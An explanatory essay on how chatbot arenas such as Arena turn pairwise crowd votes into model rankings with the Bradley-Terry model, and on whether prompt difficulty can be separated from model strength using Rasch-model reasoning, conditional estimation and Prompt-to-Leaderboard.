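# Ranking chatbots from crowd votes with Bradley-Terry and Rasch models, and whether prompt difficulty can be separated from model strength

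## How a crowd vote becomes a score

A chatbot arena is a public website that ranks language models by popular vote. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models, and votes for the better answer. A statistical procedure turns the votes into one score per model, and a leaderboard ranks the models by score. The best-known site is Arena, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, opened in May 2023 as Chatbot Arena. It later became LMArena and then, in January 2026, Arena. By June 2026 Arena counted more than 82 million votes and 10 million monthly users.

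Arena computes its scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons also used for sports teams and taste tests. The closely related Rasch model, from psychometrics (the science of measuring abilities with tests), separates the difficulty of a question from the ability of the person who answers it. Arena prompts also differ in difficulty. One user wants a limerick and another wants a proof, and models don't all receive the same prompts. Whether we can use crowd votes to distinguish a weak model from a hard prompt depends first on what a vote records.

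### From prompt to vote

A battle consists of one prompt, two anonymous answers from different models, and the user's vote on them. According to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, last updated in November 2026, the user submits a prompt, sees both answers, and votes, and the site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Before voting, the user can send follow-up prompts to the same pair. After the vote, Arena draws two new models, even if the chat continues. According to Arena's *FAQ*, a vote counts toward the ranking only if the models were anonymous when the user cast it, so votes in the mode where users pick the two models themselves don't count.

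A voter has four options: the first answer is better, the second is better, the two tie, or both are bad. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) lists these four, and LMArena has told users that they may find a tie or judge both responses below their standards. Arena's *Product Changelog* shows no change to the options between May and late October 2026. However, in a newer kind of battle that Arena inserts into ordinary one-model chats, only votes that prefer one answer to the other count, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*.

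In more than a third of the votes used in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), the voter picked no winner. Ties made up 18.7% of the votes, and another 17.0% were both-bad votes, meaning that the voter found neither answer acceptable.

LMArena (2025) published about 140,000 conversations with their votes. Each row contains the names of the two models, the conversation each had with the user, and the winner field, which has four possible values. It also includes counts of length and formatting and a few tags, such as whether the prompt involves mathematics or code. A session number links votes from one continuous chat. The release doesn't identify voters, and *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* notes that a single person may have cast several of the votes.

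A typical row therefore contains two models, one prompt, one voter and one outcome, though about 30% of votes come later in a session, when both models also receive earlier turns as context. The voter is the person who wrote the prompt, and the same prompt hardly ever appears again. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, a research version of such data with 128,287 comparisons among 53 models, comes with a warning that different pairs of models almost never share a prompt. Arena also reduces repetition by limiting how many votes it keeps on the most frequent prompts, a filter that removed around 10% of all votes in July 2025.

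### The Bradley-Terry and Rasch models

Both formulas work in logits. If an event has probability p, its odds are p/(1 − p), and its logit is the natural logarithm of the odds. An even chance has odds of 1 and a logit of 0. A 60% chance has odds of 1.5 and a logit of 0.405, and a 40% chance has a logit of −0.405. Adding or subtracting probabilities can give a result outside the range from 0 to 1, but a logit can be any real number, so sums and differences of logits are always valid logits.

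The Bradley-Terry model gives each chatbot i a single number, its strength θ_i, and sets the logit of the probability that i beats j equal to the difference between the two strengths:

ln [ P(i beats j) / P(j beats i) ] = θ_i − θ_j

Under the Bradley–Terry model, two chatbots of equal strength each have an even chance of winning a vote, and a chatbot that leads by one logit has a 73% chance. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who wrote of "playing strengths" in 1929. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry gave it its standard form in 1952.

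Suppose A beats B in 60% of votes and B beats C in 60%. Then A leads B by 0.405 logits and B leads C by the same amount, so A leads C by 0.811. Adding logits multiplies the odds, so A's odds of beating C are 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. That gives a predicted probability of 2.25/3.25, or 69%, even if nobody has compared A with C.

The Bradley-Terry model gives each chatbot a single score, which greatly reduces the data needed but is a strong assumption. Fifty-three chatbots form 1,378 pairs, each of which could have its own win rate, and the model describes them all with 52 free numbers. As Fang and colleagues point out, it cannot describe a cycle in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A. The paper that introduced Chatbot Arena assumed one score per chatbot but did not test the assumption. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) sets out to test it.

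Leaderboards print the strengths on a scale from chess, where 400 points stand for tenfold odds. One logit is therefore 400/ln 10, or about 174 points. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, give the recipe as multiplying by 400 and adding 1000, and they call the change purely cosmetic. (The factor of 400 fits strengths in powers of ten. For natural logits the factor is 174.)

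| Expected share of votes | Odds | Logits | Arena points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 1.5 | 0.405 | 70 |
| 64% | 1.78 | 0.576 | 100 |
| 69% | 2.25 | 0.811 | 141 |
| 91% | 10 | 2.303 | 400 |

Real votes are less neat than those in the example, so an analyst has to estimate the strengths. The standard method is maximum likelihood, which finds the strengths that make the observed votes most probable. For the Bradley-Terry model, this amounts to logistic regression, a routine technique for yes-or-no outcomes. Each vote becomes a row with one column per chatbot, containing 1 for the first chatbot, −1 for the second and 0 for the rest. The outcome is 1 if the first chatbot won and 0 if it lost. The regression coefficients are the estimated strengths.

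Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, cite the property that every competitor's expected number of wins under the solution equals its actual number. Suppose each pair in the example gets 100 votes, and A wins 80 of its battles against C. A then has 140 wins, B has 100 and C has 60. No set of strengths reproduces 60%, 60% and 80%, because the two 60% results imply that A beats C 69% of the time. The fitted strengths are 0.576, 0 and −0.576, which imply 64%, 64% and 76%, so each pair is off by about four percentage points. A's expected wins still add up to its actual total, since 64 plus 76 is 140.

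The Rasch model, named after the Danish statistician Georg Rasch, has the same form as Bradley-Terry, with a question in place of the opponent. If pupil i has ability θ_i and question q has difficulty b_q, the logit of the probability that the pupil answers correctly is θ_i − b_q. A pupil of ability 1 has a 73% chance of answering a question of difficulty 0 correctly, a 50% chance at difficulty 1 and a 27% chance at difficulty 2. A pupil of ability 2 has chances of 88%, 73% and 50% on the same questions, which is one logit better on each. Difficulty here means only the amount, in logits, by which a question lowers every pupil's chances equally. A test can be treated as a tournament in which pupils play only against questions, and Fang and colleagues include school-algebra data of this kind among their examples of comparison networks. But while a test records whether each pupil succeeded,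 an arena vote records which of two answers the voter preferred and, unless it is a both-bad vote, doesn't show whether either answer was good.

### What votes can fix

A quantity is identifiable if different values of it predict different data, so that unlimited data of the given kind would determine its value. Votes can identify the differences between chatbots' strengths, but not the strengths themselves. Adding 5 to every chatbot's strength leaves every difference, and therefore every predicted vote share, the same, so no number of votes could reveal the change.

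The analyst has to add one constraint and is free to choose which. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of a French arena, shifts the strengths so that they sum to zero. *RSI Arena* (2026) sets the average model at 1000 points. LMArena fixed the score of one old model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1114 so that scores could be compared across months. An Arena score by itself therefore doesn't measure quality, because the scores would stay the same if every chatbot improved by the same amount.

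The other requirement is that a chain of battles connects all the chatbots. If users had only compared A with B, and D with E, raising the scores of D and E by the same amount, however large, would not change the predictions for either pair, so the data could not be used to rank D against A.

With a finite number of votes, a chain of battles connecting the chatbots does not guarantee finite strength estimates. If A has won every battle so far, raising its strength always makes the observed votes more probable, so its estimate grows without limit. The mathematician L. R. Ford proved in 1957 exactly when finite estimates exist. As Butler and Whelan explain his result, there must be no way to divide the competitors into two groups such that one group won every game between them. This is called the Zermelo-Ford condition. With unlimited votes, any connected set of chatbots would meet it, because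 under the Bradley-Terry model even the weakest competitor sometimes wins.

For Arena, this mostly concerns new models. The site lists a model only after it has at least 1,000 votes, according to its April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, and a model is very unlikely to go unbeaten over that many. Analysts with less data can add a small penalty on large strengths, which keeps the estimates finite whatever the outcomes.

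### Arena's estimator

Arena first used Elo ratings, a system from chess that adjusts both players' ratings after every game. The winner takes points from the loser, and more points if the win was unexpected. After a draw, the higher rating falls and the lower one rises, as *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) describes. These ratings depend on the order of the votes. Angelopoulos and colleagues note that they adapt when the competitors change but do not converge on the true strength, even where there is one. Unlike a chess player, who improves and ages, a given version of a chatbot is supposed to stay the same. Late in 2023, Arena switched to fitting the Bradley-Terry model to all votes at once.

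LMArena has published its current code as *Arena-Rank*, a Python package that produces all of the site's vote-based leaderboards. It uses the logistic regression described above, with several additions that affect how to interpret a score.

Arena does not pair its models evenly, and its policy allows it to sample new and leading ones more often. To correct for this, Arena-Rank weights each battle in inverse proportion to how often that pairing occurs. In the three-model example, suppose A and C had met 1,000 times instead of 100, with A still winning 80%. An unweighted fit would widen A's lead over B from 100 points to 117, even though the votes between A and B had not changed. Weighting brings the lead back to 100. If the Bradley-Terry model held exactly, weighting would not shift the scores systematically and would only add noise. But the model is an approximation that cannot match every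 pair's results, so the weights affect which pairs the scores fit most closely. Arena states that its scores remain unbiased however it sets the sampling. That seems right if it means unbiased estimates of the scores that even sampling would give, though those scores may still misstate how particular pairs compare. Arena acknowledges that weighting widens the confidence intervals.

A tie counts as half a win for each side, so its outcome in the regression is ½ instead of 1 or 0. *RSI Arena*, which follows Arena's fit, treats both-bad votes the same way. The early Elo code reproduced in the Hugging Face discussion thread *Human level representation?* did too. Butler and Whelan remark that half-wins violate the model's assumption of two outcomes but can work well when the goal is to estimate strengths rather than probabilities.

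The treatment of ties and both-bad votes changes the scale. If the decisive votes between two chatbots split 60 to 40, the gap between them is 70 points. With ties and both-bad votes at the rates given earlier, 18.7% and 17.0%, counting both as half-wins shrinks the gap to 45 points. Dropping the both-bad votes, as *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* does, gives 54. Stanford AIMS Lab codes a both-bad vote as a loss. The 64% of votes that corresponds to a 100-point lead on a leaderboard already includes half of every undecided vote. In 1970, Roger Davidson proposed an alternative that gives ties their own probability, which is highest between equally strong competitors, and leaves the decisive votes to the Bradley-Terry formula.

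Style is another addition. Voters tend to prefer longer and more heavily formatted answers, whatever the content. Style control, which according to *RSI Arena* has been the default view of Arena's leaderboard since May 2025, adds terms for the difference between the two answers in length and in formatting such as headings, bold text and lists:

logit of P(A beats B) = θ_A − θ_B + γ × (style of A's answer − style of B's answer)

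Each style feature has a coefficient γ that captures its average effect on votes, so the strengths compare chatbots as if their answers had equal style. The regression can separate style from strength because a chatbot's style varies from one answer to the next. If a trait never varied, its effect could not be distinguished from the chatbot's strength, as Fang and colleagues explain for fixed traits in general. *What Wins a Vote?* applies the same method to French votes, and Arena has since used it to adjust for two biases in its newer battles.

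Arena used to compute its confidence intervals with the bootstrap, which resamples the data at random many times, refits the scores each time and measures their spread. In July 2025 it switched to a closed-form equation based on the central limit theorem, which gives nearly the same intervals in a fraction of the computing time. In the sample leaderboard that LMArena published with the package, based on the 2025 release, Gemini 2.5 Pro comes first with 1124 points and a variance of 10.9. The standard error is the square root of the variance, 3.3 points, so the 95% interval extends 1.96 times that, or about 6.5 points, in each direction. This interval accounts for chance in which votes were collected, but not for the possibility that one number per chatbot is the wrong description. It will also be somewhat too narrow if votes by the same person resemble one another, because the formula treats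 them as independent.

Gemini 2.5 Flash is tenth on the same list with 1061 points. It trails the first-place model by 63 points, so the first-place model is expected to win 59% of votes between the two. Gaps at the top of a leaderboard are often small, and chance can reorder models with similar scores, so Arena reports both a raw rank and a rank spread. The raw rank is the model's place by score, with no ties. The rank spread runs from the best to the worst place that the confidence intervals allow. A model's best rank is one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own. Its worst rank is one plus the number of other models whose upper ends exceed its lower end. On the sample list, Gemini 2.5 Pro can only be first, since its interval starts at 1117.6 and the runner-up's ends at 1113.8. The runner-up, an earlier preview of the same model, has an interval that starts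 at 1082, and its spread among the ten models on the list is 2 to 6.

The shortest working example in the Arena-Rank announcement loads only the columns for the first model, the second model and the winner, not the prompt. The result is a marginal score, a strength fitted to all votes at once without regard to which prompt each vote came from. A practical reason for omitting the prompt is that each one has few votes. Spread evenly, the 128,287 comparisons in the Stanford version would come to about 4,800 per chatbot and 93 per pair, but little more than one per prompt. The fitted model has no term for prompt difficulty, although some prompts were easy and others very hard, which must have affected the answers people voted on.

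## The view that difficulty cancels and need not be known

The best defense of leaving prompt difficulty out of the ranking comes from the Rasch tradition in psychometrics. Both chatbots in a battle answer the same prompt. If a hard prompt lowers their strengths by the same amount in logits, the gap between them stays the same, and so does each one's chance of winning the vote. Drawing hard prompts then doesn't put a chatbot at a disadvantage, and the ranking formula needs no term for difficulty.

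This would also mean that chatbots can be compared even if they don't all receive the same prompts. Suppose A met B only on limericks, and B met C only on proofs. Neither A's lead over B nor B's lead over C would depend on difficulty, so the two leads would still add up to A's lead over C. By contrast, a pupil who sits a harder exam gets a lower percentage, and a teacher can't compare it with a classmate's percentage on an easier exam without knowing how much harder the first exam was.

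### Two derivations

One derivation starts from how good each answer looks to the voter. Suppose the apparent quality of an answer is the chatbot's strength, minus the prompt's difficulty, plus random noise:

quality of i's answer = θ_i − b_q + noise_i

quality of j's answer = θ_j − b_q + noise_j

The voter picks the answer that looks better, so only the difference matters:

difference in quality = θ_i − θ_j + noise_i − noise_j

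The subtraction removes the prompt's difficulty, b_q, whatever its value, as long as the noise doesn't depend on the prompt. With enough votes, the split between models i and j would be the same on a limerick as on a proof, so votes from people who must pick a winner give no information about difficulty.

The exact chance of winning depends on the shape of the noise. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) shows that noise from a Gumbel distribution, which describes the largest of many random values, gives exactly the Bradley-Terry formula. Normally distributed noise gives the Thurstone-Mosteller model instead, but the fitted results are usually very similar.

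The other derivation starts from answers that simply succeed or fail. Suppose each chatbot's answer succeeds with the probability that the Rasch model gives, independently of the other answer. Then:

P(only i succeeds) = e^(θ_i − b_q) / [(1 + e^(θ_i − b_q)) (1 + e^(θ_j − b_q))]

P(only j succeeds) = e^(θ_j − b_q) / [(1 + e^(θ_i − b_q)) (1 + e^(θ_j − b_q))]

The denominators are the same, and both numerators contain the factor e^(−b_q). Dividing one probability by the other leaves e^(θ_i − θ_j). So if exactly one answer succeeds, the chance that it is i's is

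e^θ_i / (e^θ_i + e^θ_j)

which is the Bradley-Terry formula, with no trace of the prompt.

The table gives the chance of each outcome when two chatbots, with strengths 1 and 0, answer an easy, a medium and a hard prompt.

| Prompt difficulty | Both succeed | Only the stronger succeeds | Only the weaker succeeds | Both fail | Stronger chatbot's share of split outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 83.9% | 11.4% | 4.2% | 0.6% | 73.1% |
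| 0 | 36.6% | 36.6% | 13.4% | 13.4% | 73.1% |
| +2 | 3.2% | 23.7% | 8.7% | 64.4% | 73.1% |

As prompts get harder, the rate at which both chatbots fail rises from 0.6% to 64%. The rate at which exactly one succeeds also changes, but the stronger chatbot wins 73.1% of these split outcomes at every difficulty. All the information about difficulty is in the outcomes that a record of winners leaves out.

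The pass-or-fail derivation covers only split outcomes, where one chatbot succeeds and the other fails. Arena's fit also includes undecided votes, counting each as half a win for each side. If voters called a tie whenever both answers succeeded, and cast a both-bad vote whenever both failed, the stronger chatbot in the table would score 53.6% on the easy prompts, 61.6% on the medium ones and 57.5% on the hard ones. Those scores correspond to leads of 25, 82 and 52 Arena points, although the true gap of one logit is 174 points, so the scores would again depend on difficulty. The derivation therefore supports leaving prompts out only when the ranking uses decisive votes alone.

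### Andrich's account of the equivalence

The psychometrician David Andrich connected the two derivations in *Relationships Between the Thurstone and Rasch Approaches to Item Scaling* (1978). He wrote about people responding to statements, so to apply his argument to an arena, a reader has to put the prompt in the place of the person and the chatbots in the place of the statements.

Andrich began with a remark by the psychologist Louis Thurstone in 1927 that a judge comparing two handwriting specimens in a generous mood sees a little more excellence than usual in both. Thurstone treated the mood as part of the error, which should have made the errors in the two judgments correlated, yet in his analyses he consistently assumed no correlation. Andrich wrote the mood as a separate number for each judge and subtracted one judgment from the other. This canceled the mood and removed the correlation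 it had caused, which helps explain why Thurstone's assumption had worked.

In the Rasch model, a person agrees or disagrees with each statement separately, so the person's own position affects every response. That position cancels only when the analyst selects the cases in which the person agreed with one statement and disagreed with the other. Andrich writes that paired comparison eliminates the person "experimentally", while the Rasch analysis eliminates the person "statistically". Both lead to the same equation. In an arena, the site removes difficulty by giving both chatbots the same prompt, while with exam data the statistician removes it afterwards.

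Andrich also reports a practical test by Howard Wainer and two colleagues, who had people from four communities respond directly to descriptions of events that force a change in a person's life. Fifty-one events fitted the Rasch model in every community and kept the same relative positions. The researchers then gave five of these events to two groups of students as paired comparisons. After an adjustment for the zero point and the unit, the two methods gave equivalent scale values. This is good evidence that the equivalence can hold in real data. But the researchers had already selected events that behaved the same way in all four communities, and nobody selects an arena's chatbots or prompts that way.

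Schools now use the same idea to grade written work, in a method called comparative judgement. Judges look at two pieces of work and say which is better, and software fits a Bradley-Terry model to their choices. Hamilton and Tawn (2024), in *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement*, suggest that the method became popular in education partly because the formula is a form of the Rasch model, which researchers there already knew.

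### Specific objectivity

Georg Rasch came to see cancellation as a condition for any sound comparison. In *On Specific Objectivity*, Rasch (1977) traces the idea to a job he took on in 1951 for the Danish Ministry of Social Affairs, following the reading progress of 125 former pupils who had received extra teaching. Their teachers had given them harder texts as they improved, so their error counts from different years weren't comparable.

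In January 1952 about 500 schoolchildren each read two or three texts. The number of errors a child made in one text was roughly proportional to the number in the next, so Rasch modeled the expected number as the child's reading weakness multiplied by the text's difficulty. He treated reading speed the same way, with a speed for the child and an easiness for the text. If a child reads 100 words in all from two equally easy texts, the split between the texts has the same probabilities as the split between heads and tails in 100 tosses of a fair coin, whether the child reads fast or slowly. When Rasch showed this to the Norwegian economist Ragnar Frisch in 1959, Frisch kept repeating that the person parameter had been eliminated and that this was "most interesting", though Rasch says he understood why only days later.

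He then asked which other models allow this. In *On General Laws and the Meaning of Measurement in Psychology*, Rasch (1961) required that a comparison between two people not depend on which questions they answered or on who else took the test. He also required that a comparison between two questions not depend on who answered them or on which other questions were in the test. He later called such comparisons specifically objective. The word "specific" restricts the claim to a stated set of people, questions and responses. For an arena, the corresponding requirement is that A's lead over B should be the same whichever prompts visitors type and whichever other chatbots are on the site.

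*On Specific Objectivity* illustrates the idea with two ashtrays dropped from six heights. Both survive the two lowest drops and break at the two highest. At the middle heights, the heavy ashtray survives and the light one breaks. A buyer who tried only the extreme heights would wrongly conclude that the ashtrays were equally solid. Very easy and very hard prompts are like the extreme heights because they seldom produce different results for two chatbots. Under the Rasch model, comparing chatbots on such prompts takes longer, but when the results do differ, they favor the stronger chatbot by the same odds as on any other prompt.

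### Estimating strength without difficulty

Rasch's argument relies on the sufficient statistic, a summary that contains all the information in the data about a parameter. In the Rasch model, a pupil's total number of correct answers is sufficient for the pupil's ability, so knowing which questions the pupil got right adds no information about it. Likewise, the number of pupils who answered a question correctly is sufficient for its difficulty.

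Conditional estimation uses this by holding one set of totals fixed. Suppose three chatbots answer a prompt and exactly one succeeds. The chance that chatbot i is the one that succeeded is e^θ_i divided by the sum of e^θ over all three, and b_q cancels as before. With two chatbots and one success, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. If both succeed or both fail, only one pattern fits the total, so the outcome gives no information about which is stronger. Arena's regression, applied to decisive votes, is therefore the conditional estimator for a test in which two chatbots answer each question.

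For paired comparisons, if the analyst knows how often each pair met, each chatbot's total number of wins is a sufficient statistic, meaning that no other detail of the results is needed to fit the Bradley-Terry model. Hamilton and Tawn cite a 1963 proof that no other model has this property. Hamilton and colleagues give a short version of the argument. Suppose A beat B, B beat C, and C beat A. Reversing all three results leaves each chatbot with the same number of wins. If only the totals matter, the two sets of results must be equally probable. This requires the odds that A beats C to equal the odds that A beats B multiplied by the odds that B beats C, as in the Bradley-Terry model.

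Pairwise estimation is a simpler method for test data, associated with Bruce Choppin. For each pair of questions, the analyst counts the people who got only the first right and the people who got only the second right. The logarithm of the ratio of these counts estimates the difference in difficulty. raschmeas.info's *The Disappearing Beta Trick* works through an example with 500 people of ability 0 and five questions of difficulty −3, −1, 0, 1 and 3. In the counts the Rasch model predicts, rounded to whole people, 128 get the easiest question right and the next one wrong, and 17 do the reverse. The logarithm of 128/17 is 2.02, close to the true difference of 2.

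Repeating the calculation with people of ability 1, 2 or 3 gives nearly the same difficulties. At ability 3 the estimates are −2.99, −0.97, 0.03, 1.02 and 2.92. At ability 3.5 they become less accurate, and the estimate for the easiest question moves to −2.73. Almost everyone gets the two easiest questions right, so only six of the 500 people get exactly one of them right. The error comes from rounding such small counts, and unrounded numbers would have recovered the difficulties exactly.

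An arena whose visitors sent only easy prompts would have the same problem. In the earlier table, easy prompts produce a split outcome 15.5% of the time and medium prompts 50%, so it would need about three times as many battles as an arena with medium prompts to get the same number of informative results. With the same number of battles, its estimates would be less precise but not biased.

With longer tests, pairwise counting has a further drawback. A person who answers five questions contributes to ten pairs, and those pairs aren't independent, because each answer appears in four of them. Yang and Ma (2024), in *Random pairing MLE for estimation of item parameters in Rasch model*, solve this by using each answer at most once:

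1. For each person, divide the questions that the person answered into pairs at random, with no question in two pairs.
2. Discard every pair in which the person got both right or both wrong.
3. Treat each remaining pair as a battle, which the question that the person got wrong wins as the harder one.
4. Fit the Bradley-Terry model to these battles by maximum likelihood.

The ability of the person cancels within each pair, as in the pass-or-fail derivation. The battles are also independent of one another, which allowed the authors to prove how accurate the estimates are. Suppose there are n people, and each answers any given question with probability p, so that a question gets about np answers. With high probability, the largest error in any difficulty is at most a constant times

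√(log n / (np))

The constant grows with the spread of abilities and difficulties. The guarantee holds only if people answer at least two questions each on average and np exceeds a multiple of (log n)³ that also grows with the spread. An earlier result shows that no method can improve on 1/√(np) by more than a constant factor in the worst case, so random pairing is close to the best possible. Quadrupling the answers per question roughly halves the error.

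Random pairing loses some information because it leaves most possible pairs unused. Yang and Ma recover much of it by repeating the random division and averaging the estimates. In simulations with 50 questions and 10,000 people, each answering about a tenth of the questions, the average over enough divisions matched or slightly beat a method that used every pair. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true value 95.1% of the time.

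The paper also analyzes answers by 1,000 people to five problems from the Law School Admission Test. The third problem was the hardest by simple count, with 553 correct answers, against 709 for the next hardest. With random pairing, its estimated difficulty was 1.11 logits, with a 99% interval from 0.83 to 1.39, entirely above the intervals of the other four. Everyone had answered every problem, so the simple counts already gave the right order. Turning the answers into battles preserved that order and added a usable measure of uncertainty. The method is more useful when people answer different questions and simple counts mislead.

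If difficulty cancels, the precision of a ranking depends on which chatbots met and how often. Yang and Ma (2026), in *Graph-monotone entrywise guarantees for MLE and Rank Centrality on general comparison graphs*, tested this on the votes that LMArena released in 2025, using the 30 chatbots with the most comparisons. They drew two samples of up to 1,650 votes each. Both gave every chatbot the same number of battles, but one repeated battles within groups of three, while the other added new random pairings. The sample with new pairings produced scores closer to those fitted on held-out votes. Those reference scores also ignored prompts, so the experiment measured sampling error and did not test whether difficulty cancels.

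### What an exam reveals and a vote does not

Randomly pairing exam answers produces battles from which the original answers can't be recovered. With enough answers per pupil and per question, an exam determines every ability and difficulty, except for a constant that could be added to all of them. Comparing two pupils on the same questions gives the difference in their abilities, and comparing two questions answered by the same pupils gives the difference in their difficulties. In a crossed design, where 50 chatbots each answer the same 1,000 prompts, the Rasch model has 1,050 parameters, and one constraint makes them all identifiable.

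Votes that record only a winner identify only the chatbots' strengths, again up to a common shift. Each prompt's difficulty could take any value without changing the prediction for any vote, so collecting more votes doesn't help, even if every pair of chatbots answers the same prompt a thousand times.

Two arenas could have the same chatbots but prompts of different difficulty. A chatbot of strength 1 would give a good answer 95% of the time in an arena where every prompt has difficulty −2, and 27% of the time in one where every prompt has difficulty +2. If voters always name a winner according to the quality difference in the first derivation, the two arenas will publish the same leaderboard, apart from chance. Visitors to the second arena would get good answers less often, but they couldn't tell this from its leaderboard. Detecting the difference requires some record of absolute quality,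 which both-bad votes partly provide.

The claim that difficulty need not be known therefore holds only for ranking chatbots by strength. Judging whether a chatbot is good enough for a task requires knowing the difficulty b_q.

### A separate difficulty for every battle

A careful analyst might still give every battle its own difficulty. The analyst can do this in standard Rasch software by entering each chatbot as a pupil and each battle as a question that only two pupils answered, with a 1 for the winner and a 0 for the loser. *Paired Comparisons with Standard Rasch Software* (Linacre, 1997) explains that this makes every estimated gap in strength exactly twice as large as it should be.

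The reason takes a few steps. The software looks for strengths and difficulties that make the expected totals match the observed totals. Every battle has exactly one winner, so the two chances of success in it must add up to 1. This happens only if the fitted difficulty lies midway between the two fitted strengths, which we can write as s_i and s_j:

difficulty of the battle = (s_i + s_j) / 2

Chatbot i is then ahead of the difficulty by only half of its lead over j. But the software also has to match i's actual record. If i has won R_i battles against j and lost R_j, half the fitted gap must equal ln(R_i / R_j), and therefore

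s_i − s_j = 2 × ln(R_i / R_j)

The Bradley-Terry estimate is ln(R_i / R_j), without the factor of 2. If a chatbot wins 60% of its battles against another, the software would report a gap of 0.811 logits (141 Arena points) instead of 0.405 logits (70 points). Putting 0.811 logits into the Bradley-Terry formula would give a predicted win rate of 69%.

The order of the chatbots stays the same, and Linacre corrects the estimates by halving the reported strengths and dividing the reported standard errors by 1.4. He applied this correction to a 1971 chess tournament in Venice. The winner, Browne, won seven of his eight games that weren't draws. His estimated strength was 2.78 logits after halving, so the software's original figure was about 5.6.

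The doubling is an extreme case of a known problem with joint maximum likelihood, which estimates abilities and difficulties together. Jerzy Neyman and Elizabeth Scott showed in 1948 that maximum likelihood can be inconsistent when the number of parameters grows with the data, meaning that its estimates may not approach the true values however much data is collected. *Statistical Inference for Noisy Incomplete Binary Matrix* (2021) describes this problem in the Rasch model, where the joint estimates of difficulty approach the wrong values if the number of questions stays fixed while the number of people grows. *Maximum likelihood estimation in the sparse Rasch model* (2025) traces the result to papers from 1973 and 1995. In an arena, the chatbots correspond to the fixed set of questions and the battles to the growing number of people, since each new battle adds a difficulty with only two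 results to estimate it from. More votes would therefore make the estimated gaps between chatbots more precise without correcting the doubling.

*Examining Exams Using Rasch Models and Assessment of Measurement Invariance* (2024) explains the two usual ways to deal with unwanted parameters. Statisticians can assume that the parameters follow a normal distribution and average over it, or they can condition on the totals, which removes the parameters. Conditioning has the advantage of needing no assumption about how difficult the prompts are. For battles with a winner, it gives the Bradley-Terry model, which leaves prompts out.

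Some in the Rasch community dispute that joint estimates are biased for ordinary tests. In *An "Estimation Bias" Shootout in the Wild West*, Linacre, Chan and Adams (2013) argue this with an invented record of the sharpshooters Annie Oakley and Lillian Smith, who each faced Frank Butler in three successive years. Annie beat Frank twice and Lillian beat him once, with exactly one of the two women winning each year. Conditional estimation gives odds of 2 to 1 for Annie against Lillian, and joint estimation gives 4 to 1. Linacre, Chan and Adams prefer 4 to 1 because Annie's odds against Frank are 2 to 1, Frank's odds against Lillian are 2 to 1, and odds multiply.

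That reasoning is sound if Frank was equally good every year. But then both women should sometimes win in the same year, or both lose. If the contests were independent, exactly one of them would win in only five years out of nine, and Annie would win four of those for every one that Lillian won. Conditional estimation would then give 4 to 1 as well. Three years are too few to tell, but a long record in which exactly one of them always won, with Annie winning twice as often, would contradict the assumptions behind the 4 to 1 figure. The case for conditioning therefore seems stronger. The dispute matters little for arenas, because the authors agree that joint estimates need correcting when two competitors meet directly.

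### Where cancellation fails

All of these results assume that a prompt's difficulty lowers both chatbots' strengths by the same number of logits. Rasch knew how important this kind of assumption was. *On Specific Objectivity* contains a theorem for the case in which one number describes each object, one number describes each test, and together they determine the result. In that case, specifically objective comparisons are possible if and only if some change of scale turns the result into a sum of a term for the object and a term for the test. Otherwise, the outcome of a comparison depends on which test is used.

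Suppose chatbot A has strength 1 and chatbot B has strength 0, but a certain kind of proof lowers A's strength by 2 logits and B's by only 0.5. On those prompts B is ahead by half a logit and wins 62% of the votes. Difficulty doesn't cancel here because it differs between the two chatbots, and A's overall lead depends on how many visitors ask for such proofs.

Cancellation can fail even if no prompt favors a particular chatbot. Yang and Ma point out that random pairing stops working in a common extension of the Rasch model that multiplies strength by a factor, which in an arena would be the prompt's sharpness. This factor remains after the additive difficulty cancels. On a prompt with a factor of 2, a gap of one logit becomes two logits, and the stronger chatbot wins 88% of split outcomes instead of 73%.

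Andrich insisted that independence from the sample is only a hypothesis until it is checked. The check is to estimate the scale separately in groups that differ systematically, such as people with high and low total scores, and see whether the gaps between scale values agree. For an arena, this means estimating the chatbots' strengths separately on easy and hard prompts, or on poems and proofs. Splitting the votes at random would not test this, because both halves would contain roughly the same mix of prompts and would agree even if each kind of prompt had its own ranking.

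## The view that strength depends on the prompt

Suppose the votes fail Andrich's check, and A beats B on proofs but loses to B on poems. A then has one strength on proofs and another on poems, and its overall score is a blend that depends on how often visitors ask for each. Someone who holds this view would give up on separating a single strength from prompt difficulty and would produce a different ranking for each prompt.

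The simplest way to do that is to fit the Bradley-Terry model separately to each category of prompt, but this takes a lot of votes. *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (Frick, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of SQL, a language for querying databases. SQL prompts make up 0.6% of Arena's total, and a stable ranking needs 3,000 to 5,000 votes, so the site would have to collect at least 500,000 votes in total to rank chatbots on SQL. This method can't rank chatbots on a single prompt, because almost every prompt has only one vote.

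### How Prompt-to-Leaderboard works

Frick and colleagues train a language model to predict the ranking from the text of the prompt. For a prompt z, it outputs one Bradley-Terry coefficient per chatbot, and the formula becomes

ln [ P(i beats j on z) / P(j beats i on z) ] = θ_i(z) − θ_j(z)

If the coefficients were the same for every prompt, this would be the ordinary marginal score. The training has four steps:

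1. Start with a small language model that can already follow instructions. The researchers tried six, with between 135 million and 7 billion parameters.
2. Remove its last layer, which gives the probabilities of the next word, and substitute a layer with one output per chatbot, 130 in all.
3. Feed in the prompt from a past battle, without either answer. The difference between the outputs for the two chatbots in that battle is the predicted logit of the vote.
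4. Adjust the network so that the actual vote becomes more probable, and go once through the data, up to 1.5 million votes.

Each vote involves only two of the 130 outputs directly, but it also adjusts the layers that all the outputs share. A vote on one SQL query therefore affects the predictions for similar queries, including ones nobody has sent yet.

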